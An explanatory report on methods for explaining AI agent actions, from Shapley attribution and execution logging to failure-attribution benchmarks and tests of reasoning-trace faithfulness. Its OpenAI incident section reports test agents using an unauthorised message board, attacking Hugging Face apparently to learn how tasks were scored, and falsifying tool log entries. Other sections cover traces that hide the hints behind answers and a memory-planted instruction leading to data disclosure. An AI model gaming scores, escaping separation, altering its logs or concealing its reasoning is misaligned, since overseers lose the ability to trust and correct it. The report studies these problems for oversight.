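Shapley values are more useful to developers deciding how to build an agent, provided the agent can still run when they remove or replace a part. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a small language model, including tools, memory and planning instructions. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177, where a perfect score is 1, and planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that it lowered the agent's score on average. With a stronger model, Claude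 Haiku 4.5, adding other components alongside tools made almost no difference.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures each component's contribution by replacing it instead of removing it. Each of an agent's four modules ran on either a weak default model or the model under test, giving 16 combinations to test. On ticket-ordering tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four modules raised the success rate from about 20% to 63%. Measured by Shapley values, most of the gain came from the module that carries out actions (0.217) and the one that reasons (0.186). These values depend on the default model, since they measure improvement over it. They are also averages over many tasks, so they could help an airline choose a better model but could not show what went wrong with one passenger's booking.

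*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores an agent's tools by rerunning the agent with different subsets of them. This suits agents with several tools that can do similar jobs. In the airline case, it would probably give the cancellation tool a high score, but the airline could have guessed that without the method.

### Earlier methods for game-playing agents

Researchers were trying to explain sequences of actions before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of the early work on explaining such agents used video games. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's next move, while policy summaries show selected moments from its play. Causal explanations use a model of how events in the game affect one another to answer questions about why the agent took an action. Reward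 decomposition splits the reward that the agent expects from an action into separate types:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here, s is the state of the game and a is the action. A viewer might see, for example, that an agent attacked because the expected gain from damaging an enemy outweighed the expected loss of its own units.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two of these methods, saliency maps and reward bars, on 124 people who were not experts. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game under one of four treatments, and the researchers scored how well they understood the agent. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars understood it significantly better than the control group did.

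Saliency maps can still reveal a bad strategy. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a survey of 31 students who watched an agent that relied on "hint pixels" instead of playing the game properly. Without the maps, 68% thought the agent was mainly watching the ball. With them, 68% noticed that it was using the hints. However, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers often used saliency maps to support unfalsifiable claims, and recommended using the maps to generate hypotheses instead.

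Reward decomposition had the advantage of showing values that the agent learned during training and used to make decisions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that reward decomposition substantially improved people's understanding, while policy summaries helped little. Reward decomposition is hard to apply to the airline's agent, because a language model chooses its next action by generating text and does not normally calculate a separate expected reward for each option. Policy summaries are easier to apply, since the airline could review a selection of conversations, but that would not explain why one of them went wrong.

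### Scoring one choice at one step

Attribution works better for explaining why the agent chose one action over the alternatives at a single step. The inputs are then passages of text, such as the fare policy, the ticket data and the passenger's messages. A language model will still produce a next action if some of these are missing, so every combination of passages has a value, and Zhu and colleagues' objection is much weaker.

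Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, feed the record of a run back to the model one piece at a time. They measure how much each piece raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gain(i) = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Here, a is the action and C₁, C₂ and so on are the pieces of the record in order. The method then looks for the most important sentences in the high-scoring pieces by deleting each sentence and by showing the model only that sentence. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that the customer did not request. The method traces the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. Because there was no software error, a search for failed steps would have missed the problem.

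Qian and colleagues ran a test on eight agent runs that they built themselves. The top-scoring sentence matched one chosen by human annotators in 15 of 16 cases (94%), compared with 13 of 16 (81%) for a simpler method that deletes one sentence at a time, a difference of only two cases. The annotators chose the sentences they thought most likely to have influenced the agent, so the test is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

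*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) lets the investigator ask a question that determines the alternative action, whereas in *The Why Behind the Action* the investigator does not specify one. In one example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. An investigator who asks which policy led to the cancellation gets a rule about the number of passengers, while one who asks where the reservation number came from gets the customer's request.

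One method compares the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question. It then measures how much each part of the history affects the preference for the real action over the alternative, giving more weight to parts relevant to the question. The calculation uses small, openly available models, so an investigator does not need access to the model that runs the agent.

The system identified the correct source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues asked directly. Two older methods that delete parts of the input scored between 32% and 45%, although they could not take the question into account. An investigator could use the system's results as leads, but more than a third of them would be wrong.

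In some cases, a different model was better at finding the source than the model that had taken the action. This suggests that the test partly rewards finding a sensible reason in the record, whether or not it influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the visible history, not the model's internal computation, and that it does not assign responsibility.

In the airline case, an investigator could ask why the agent cancelled the ticket at a3 rather than changing it. If the agent had written down its false belief that the ticket could not be changed, a good method should find it. The investigator would then have to ask why the agent formed that belief in s1, and might trace it to the basic economy paragraph in the policy. Each answer explains only one step, so investigators also need to examine the whole execution record. Chaduvula and colleagues compare this approach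 directly with attribution.

### Who chooses the explanation

Whoever runs one of these methods has to make choices, such as which applicants to use for comparison or which alternative action to consider. An engineer fixing a fault has every reason to choose well, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company explaining a decision to someone who wants to challenge it does not have the same incentive. They call a situation cooperative if everyone involved has the same goal, and adversarial if their interests conflict, as when a bank has to explain a loan refusal to the applicant.

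The lender in the earlier example could change its explanation without changing its model. Suppose it compares the applicant with people who earn €30,000 on average and have missed no payments, instead of with all applicants. The average score in this group is 50. Income now has a Shapley value of 0 and missed payments a value of −10. Both calculations are correct, but the lender can now say that income played no part in the result, even though income had the larger effect in the first comparison.

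Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in real data. They used four attribution algorithms to explain one model's prediction of whether one person earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave a large weight to age, while another method ranked capital gains highest. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also trained one medical classifier properly and another on random labels, and the SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

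A regulator could reduce this freedom by requiring a particular method and comparison group. But the company would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues found that two models agreeing on 94% of their predictions could give different explanations for the same person. Lundberg and Lee's proof also leaves a choice open, because it guarantees a single answer only after someone has decided how to calculate v.

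Counterfactuals are useful in a dispute because they can be checked. If a bank tells an applicant that another €10,000 of income would have been enough, the applicant can reapply with that income and see whether the bank approves the loan. This helps someone who wants a loan next year, but not someone who suspects discrimination, because the bank can choose a true counterfactual that leaves out the suspected factor.

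Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can submit cases to the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. Their argument addresses European transparency law and covers explanations of individual decisions based on tabular data. They accept that these explanation methods are useful for debugging and research, where the people involved share a goal.

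The argument seems at least as strong for agents, because there are more choices to make. If the passenger claimed compensation, the airline could explain why its agent cancelled the ticket rather than doing nothing, and point to the passenger's request to fly on Friday. If it explained why the agent cancelled the ticket rather than changing it, it would have to point to the misread rule. Both explanations could be accurate, but only the second would support the claim. Letting the passenger's adviser or a regulator choose the question would take that decision away from the airline.

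An examiner could also test a copy of the agent on a set of standard tickets, using a mock booking database. The examiner could run each case several times and count the wrongful cancellations without relying on the airline's explanation.

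## Explaining an agent from the record of what it did

To explain a whole run rather than a single choice, an investigator has to know how each step led to the next. The execution record contains the evidence for this if it is detailed enough. For agents, the exact text the model received before it chose each action matters a great deal, but ordinary software logs often leave it out.

### What a useful record holds

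*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing system that logs the agent's standing instructions, the full text assembled before each call to the model, every tool call and every change to a file. It also logs which stored memories the software selected, how it presented them to the model, and how they changed. A researcher can then look up what information the agent had at a given step instead of guessing from its final output. The system records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the model behind a name can change.

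*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds rules and approvals to the record. It records an action as the model proposed it and as the software carried it out, along with the automatic checks on it, their verdicts, the policy version in force and any human approval. All these entries must be linked to the same run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, does not count isolated records of model or tool calls as an execution log.

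| Part of the record | What it could settle in the airline case |
|---|---|
| Instructions and policy text, with version | Whether the agent received the current fare rules, and all of them |
| Tool calls and results | That the lookup correctly returned "standard economy", and that the cancellation came before the attempt to book Friday |
| Memory reads and writes | When the agent noted that the ticket could not be changed, if it wrote this down |
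| Model and software versions | Which other conversations ran on the same set-up |
| Checks and approvals | That no check examined the cancellation, and that the passenger agreed only to the Friday flight |

Designers disagree about whether to store reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it acts. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves them out because they vary between models, they may contain private or commercially sensitive material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. But without traces, the airline's record could miss the false belief in s1, which was not a tool call. Unless the agent saved that belief to memory, the investigator would see only a correct lookup followed by a search for Friday flights, and would have to infer the belief.

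*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its own account of its work, separate software records its commands and file changes, and a third program scores how well the two match. A good match would show that the agent had described its actions accurately, but not that it had given its real reasons, because those leave no independent trace in the log.

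### Working back from the cancellation

An investigator would start with the damage, the passenger's lost booking. The tool log shows that action a3 removed it. The model's input before a3 included a plan to cancel the Thursday booking and then book Friday, and earlier entries show that this plan followed the note that the ticket could not be changed. The ticket data from the lookup was correct, so the error must have come from the fare rules or from how the model used them.

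Investigators can distinguish these possibilities by checking the record of the policy text the model received. If the model received only the paragraph on basic economy tickets, the software that fetched the policy left out the relevant rule. If it received an old version, the airline had failed to update its documents. If it received both current rules, the model misapplied them. Each problem needs a different fix, and investigators could not tell which one occurred from a log of tool calls alone.

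*TRACE* (2026) includes a test case of the second kind. An outdated instruction file lets an agent send invoices under $50,000 through ordinary payment, although the correct limit is $25,000. When a $45,000 invoice arrives, the expected failure is that the agent sends it to the wrong department and then ignores two signs that purchasing staff still have to review it. Someone who read only the later steps might blame the agent for ignoring those signs and never check the instruction file.

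The investigator would then check the approvals, which cover the Friday flight but not the cancellation. Finally, the airline could use the version numbers to search for other standard tickets that the same set-up had cancelled, to find out whether this had affected one passenger or several hundred.

### Using a judge and a checklist

A person can read a six-step run, but an airline with a million conversations a year needs a quicker method. In a February 2026 paper, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model read execution records and mark violations against a checklist of rubrics. For comparison, they also tested attribution methods on a simpler task.

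The simpler task was to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. The researchers made small changes to the advertisements and checked whether the attribution scores still ranked the words in a similar order. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. A stable ranking can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision, but these methods at least produced consistent rankings on the kind of problem they were designed for.

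For the agents, Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 airline tasks from TAU-bench (called τ-bench in this report) and 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which require finding information on the web. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28 of the airline tasks, and GPT-4.1 completed only two of the web tasks. The researchers gave the judge, GPT-5, a record of the agent's actions and the responses to them, but did not tell it whether the run had succeeded. The airline results were as follows.

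| Violation marked by the judge | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% | 2.7 |
| Departed from a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Acted out of line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Failed to notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% | 0.7 |

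An agent loses track of state when its picture of the situation no longer matches the facts, as the airline's agent did in s1. This was the violation most strongly linked to failure. Chaduvula and colleagues report that it "reduces success probability by 49%", which is a relative figure. Runs with the violation succeeded 37.5% of the time and runs without it 73.5%, a difference of 36 percentage points.

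The study cannot support the word "reduces", because the researchers observed the violations and did not cause or correct them. A complicated request could make an agent lose track and also make it fail for other reasons. The judge may also have guessed some outcomes from the conversation, for instance when an agent apologised for a missing booking. In the last row of the table, runs with incorrect tool use succeeded more often than runs without it (70% against 57%), but that is not a reason to encourage faulty tool calls. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been attempting more complex operations and recovering from small mistakes. To show that losing track causes failure, somebody would have to correct the state in a set of failing runs, rerun them and count how many succeed.

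The samples are also small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If losing track were unrelated to failure, a gap this wide would still arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the study made 12 such comparisons across its two tests. On the web tasks, the judge marked the violation about equally often in failed and successful runs, but only two runs succeeded, so this is very weak evidence either way. The judge also decided that the agent had acted out of line with the user's goal in both successful runs.

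Chaduvula and colleagues then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and used SHAP to explain the model's predictions. The marks for the user's goal, state tracking and correct tool use influenced those predictions most. This is a reasonable summary of what separated good runs from bad ones, but an investigator could not use it to find which rule an agent broke in a particular run.

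The study concludes that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in agent runs and that rubrics applied to the record can. The evidence against attribution is better than the evidence for rubrics. A rubric points to a type of fault in a particular run, which the SHAP ranking does not, but the study had no independent answer key showing what had gone wrong in each run, so it could not measure how often the judge was right.

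### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation of an agent should always come with the means to check it. Their "Minimal Explanation Packet" contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signs of how reliable it is. For a simple classifier, these might be a list of influential words, the original text and prediction, and a measure of how stable the list is. For an agent, the explanation is an account that links the agent's reasoning to its actions, and the evidence comes from the execution record.

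In the airline case, the explanation could be that the agent applied the basic economy rule to a standard ticket and cancelled it. The evidence would be the ticket data, the policy text, the agent's note, the passenger's message and the cancellation call. The reliability checks might include the judge's mark for losing track of state and the results of a replay. If an engineer corrected the note and the agent then changed the ticket in nine out of ten reruns, a reader would have good reason to accept the explanation.

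A replay lets the reader judge whether an explanation is faithful by more than its wording. But the packet does not prevent the selective explanations that Bordt and colleagues describe, because an airline that compiled its own packet could choose which evidence to include. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their analysis and did not test whether it helped anyone diagnose a failure.

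### Finding the step that caused a failure

Other researchers have built tests from records of failed runs, each labelled with the step that caused the failure and, where several agents worked together, the agent responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on records from Who&When, the best-known of these tests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a test of 220 failed runs with much fuller records.

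| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, without inputs and run details | 54% | 17% |

Models find the right agent more easily than the right step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. This doesn't help an airline that uses a single agent. The scores on the long runs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so the gap between the best and worst models on that set is only four runs. Even the best model named the wrong step more often than the right one.

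The last two rows are the strongest evidence for keeping full records. The Who&When dataset includes what the agents produced but not what they received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of its cases for that reason. When they removed inputs and run details from their own records, the judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy only slightly, from 30% to 33%. The judge knew the correct answer to the agent's task in all these tests. Without it, accuracy with full records was 26%.

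Human experts did not fully agree either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. They had to settle the uncertain cases by discussion.

Some of this disagreement may be about what "the cause" means. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest step whose error led to the failure, which in the airline case is the misread rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first change to the database that makes the correct result impossible to reach, which is the cancellation. Chen, Wang and colleagues move the blame to a later step if some component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the airline had used a checking agent to review cancellations and it had missed this mistake, they would blame the checker.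 An engineer rewriting the agent's instructions needs the first answer, and one adding a safeguard needs the second. A court deciding whether the airline took enough care might care most about the third.

Failed runs often have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs from the airline and retail parts of τ-bench and could confirm a decisive step in only 11% of them (nearly 40% for airline and about 2% for retail). In most of the others, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while it could still have finished the task. The labels for these runs mark the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. The agents in this study succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and better agents may fail in other ways.

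Some published results look much better. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs of a newer test, Who&When Pro, because models already find nearly all the errors in them. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators made its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the agent then failed. This makes the labels unusually trustworthy, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one of the agent's own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the answer. On a test that mixes inserted and natural errors, it found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. The airline's agent made its error unaided, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what the airline could expect.

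### Explaining behaviour that is not a failure

People also need explanations when an agent does what it should, or refuses to do something. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun et al., August 2026) presents a test with 1,351 runs: 409 actions that served the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. A label on each run identifies the part of the record that mainly caused the behaviour, such as a user's instruction, a tool result or a stored memory. In one example, an instruction saved in memory leads an agent to disclose banking records several steps later.

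One simple method adds the parts of the record in order, as Qian and colleagues did, and another removes them one at a time. In a test of both, the first ranked the labelled cause highest in 37% of runs and the second in 54%.

Neither method was better for every kind of behaviour. For actions that served the user's task, adding parts in order found the cause in 62% of runs and removing them found it in 37%. For refusals, adding found it in 15% and removing in 70%. An investigator would therefore need to know which method suits the behaviour in question before relying on its result. When the cause of an unsafe action came immediately before it, the removal method ranked the cause first in 85% of cases, but only in 37% when other steps came in between. The airline's error came three steps before the cancellation, so it is one of the harder cases.

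Language models helped write the labels, and Chen, Sun and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. A method may therefore sometimes score low because it found a different reasonable cause.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much specialists could learn from these records.

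The investigators could reconstruct the main events with some confidence. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check how complete their material was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

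The investigators were less sure about the agents' motives. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Much of the agents' communication before the attack was about the scoring, which supports this conclusion. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but very few held back because of it.

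The figures on individual motives are less reliable. An AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as showing an interest in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged scoring to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. The classifications also rest largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning traces, which may not reflect their actual reasoning.

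Most of the transcripts lacked some small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool entries the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries METR found looked like small tests. It saw no sign of anything larger but could not rule it out. Investigators of ordinary software failures rarely have to check whether the software altered its own log, but with capable agents it is now reasonable to check, so the record should be stored where the agent cannot access it.

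The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's conduct without making clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught these errors but expected there were others, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

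They also had no access to the model that ran most of the agents, so they could not test whether changing its instructions changed its behaviour. OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

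### Records that nobody will read

METR's transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. The analysis agents alone wrote more than a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Few organisations would do this for a serious incident, let alone for one cancelled booking. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing failures by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency even in shorter records of dozens or hundreds of steps.

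*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing each reader a different view of the same record. Developers could see detailed runs and errors, while auditors would see policy versions, permissions and any times someone overrode the system. A person affected by an action would see only a few lines covering that action, the reason given for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

For long runs, a language model will usually choose those lines, and it can pick the wrong step. A passenger could not detect such a mistake from the summary, but an adviser with access to the full record might. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends that records contain as little personal data as an audit allows. This gives companies a good reason to delete material, though a less honest company could use it as an excuse. Whatever logging duties the law imposes, if an airline keeps the summary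 but deletes the record, the passenger's adviser has nothing to check the summary against.

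## What the agent says about itself, and checks on its inner workings

The quickest way to get an explanation of an agent's action is to ask the agent. The passenger could ask the airline's agent why it cancelled the booking and get a fluent answer within seconds, without anyone searching the execution record. But the model that misread the fare rule would also write that answer, which could be plausible without reflecting why the model acted as it did. An investigator can check the answer by changing the model's input and observing what it does, or by examining the model's internal computation.

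### Four kinds of account

| Kind of account | How it comes about | What it might contain in the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The model writes it before acting | "Economy ticket. Economy tickets cannot be changed. Cancel, then book Friday." |
| Summary of the trace | Software condenses the trace for display | "Checked the fare rules and planned a rebooking." |
| Explanation after the answer | The model writes it on request, once the action is over | "Your fare did not allow changes, so I cancelled it." |
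| Adaptive dialogue | The model and the user exchange questions, and the model adjusts to what the user knows | A question about whether the passenger wants to know why it cancelled or why it did not ask first |

Only the raw trace exists before the action, so only it could have helped cause the action. A model generates each new word from the text before it, including its own trace, so a false line in the trace can lead to a wrong cancellation. An explanation written afterwards may be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct its reasons. The summary in the table is true but omits the misread rule, which is what the airline needs to know.

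Developers have reasons to keep raw traces from the public. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could train models on them, and that the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders instead, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. Some developers have already shared raw traces with METR on agreed terms.

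Outsiders who get only a summary of a model's reasoning can't tell what it has left out. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could work out if a statement followed from a set of facts. OpenAI supplied only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and 14 of the summaries for wrong answers contained no reasoning, either because the model had reasoned badly or because the summary had dropped the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full traces revealed more. In 91 cases the model correctly answered that a statement could not be proved, but only 11% of those traces named the fact that was actually missing. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought the model was reasoning well.

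An explanation written afterwards from the full record can also be inaccurate. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a language model explained 26 runs directly from their records, and human raters rejected 46% of its explanations as unfaithful to those records.

### A conversation that adapts to the user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue for agentic interpretability, a conversation over several turns in which the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and explains itself accordingly. "Agentic" describes the way of explaining, so the idea applies to any language model that can hold a conversation, whether or not it runs an agent.

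Kim and colleagues expect this to suit individual users better than a fixed explanation, and to stop people's understanding from falling further behind as models improve. They also hope models can teach people things no human yet knows. In earlier work, chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero, and a conversational version could set puzzles just beyond a player's current ability. They also suggest that a model trained on a project's whole history could show developers patterns they had missed. These are all proposals, and the paper reports no experiment.

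Kim and colleagues concede that explanation through conversation is hard to test. They call it "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the user's replies help determine what the model explains next, which makes the user part of the method being tested. Two users with the same training may take the conversation in different directions, and small differences in wording can change the model's replies. This makes it hard to reproduce results or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest instead testing whether users can predict the model's behaviour afterwards, measuring whether they do better at a further task, and letting other language models stand in for users in early trials.

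They also accept that models often cannot accurately explain their own behaviour, and that talking to a deceptive model may not reveal important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, they prefer inspecting the model's internals.

An adaptive conversation could help the passenger by establishing which "why" they meant. In a dispute, though, two passengers with the same complaint could come away with different accounts, which would not happen with a fixed explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end of the conversation, which people could compare and criticise. The report would still be the model's own account and would need the same checks as any other.

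### Testing a trace with a hint

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first gave each model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. Young then repeated the question with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the trace acknowledged it:

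faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

The test works because the researcher planted one cause of the answer and so knows what a faithful trace should include, which nobody knows for ordinary questions.

The best-known figures on how often reasoning traces mention the hints that influenced an answer come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more, but their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

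Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young then evaluated the traces with two methods, Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models.

| Model | Faithfulness rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithfulness rate, judged by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
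| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The rates are mostly higher than those from 2025, but this is weak evidence that models have become more open about their reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to about 75%, which Young thinks is probably due to more obvious hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement, and possibly updates to the model. The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79% for a supposedly leaked answer key, but only 36% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the set of hints and the judge, and a rule requiring traces to be "90% faithful" would mean little unless it specified all three.

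Young also used a cruder keyword search to compare the traces with the final answers. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the instructions asked them only to select an option, so some answers may have left out the hint for brevity. Someone who saw only the answers would still have missed most of the disclosures in the traces.

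### Influences that arrive through a tool

In Young's test the hint is part of the question, but an agent gets much of its information through tools, as the airline's agent did with both the fare policy and the ticket data. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears. They asked 15 models with public weights, including several released in 2026, for views on contested issues such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They also gave each model identically worded evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

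They counted a trace as open about this only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is stricter than mentioning the preference. The share of all cases in which the model followed the preference silently is then:

silent share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those traces record the decision, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

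All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. Traces also revealed less when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a plain summary.

Telling the models to name their sources and say how each had shaped the answer did not reliably help. The gap between how open they were about tool results and about user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about user messages.

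Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to pick out the answers that models had tailored to the user. Reading the traces improved its accuracy slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the preference came through a tool.

The experiment used a single tool call that the researchers had written, and it concerned opinions, not fare rules. If the pattern carries over, the traces of the airline's agent will probably be least informative about the documents and database results that determine most of its actions.

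Agents that divide the work among several models add another difficulty. Suppose one model summarises the fare policy incorrectly and a second decides to cancel the ticket based on that summary. The second model's trace could accurately record sensible reasoning from a false premise, so someone who read only that trace would not find the mistake.

### What the leading developers report

Outsiders can test models with public weights, but for most leading commercial models they depend on what the developers disclose. Davies and Bearman reviewed the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and less faithful in some scenarios. The model could complete many more tasks without writing a trace, and was better at controlling what its traces contained. Such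 control makes deliberate concealment easier, although it does not mean that a model misleads anyone.

Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than before but still readable and informative. It did not systematically report on faithfulness. The three companies use different tests, so their results cannot be ranked.

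Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because each detects a different problem. A hint test finds reasons that the model made up after settling on its answer. Deleting or altering parts of the trace shows whether the answer depends on them. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning can reveal hidden content. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying information that a human reader could not see. They found no leading developer that reports all three tests.

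### When a trace leaves something out

A trace can be unfaithful in several ways, some more important than others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful trace. The airline agent's trace might read, "Economy tickets cannot be changed, so cancel this one."

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step should be able to change the result. If an investigator replaced "cannot" with "can" and the agent still cancelled, the sentence was irrelevant.
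- *Causal dependence*: the action should follow from the stated reasons and not from something else, such as an instruction to keep conversations short.
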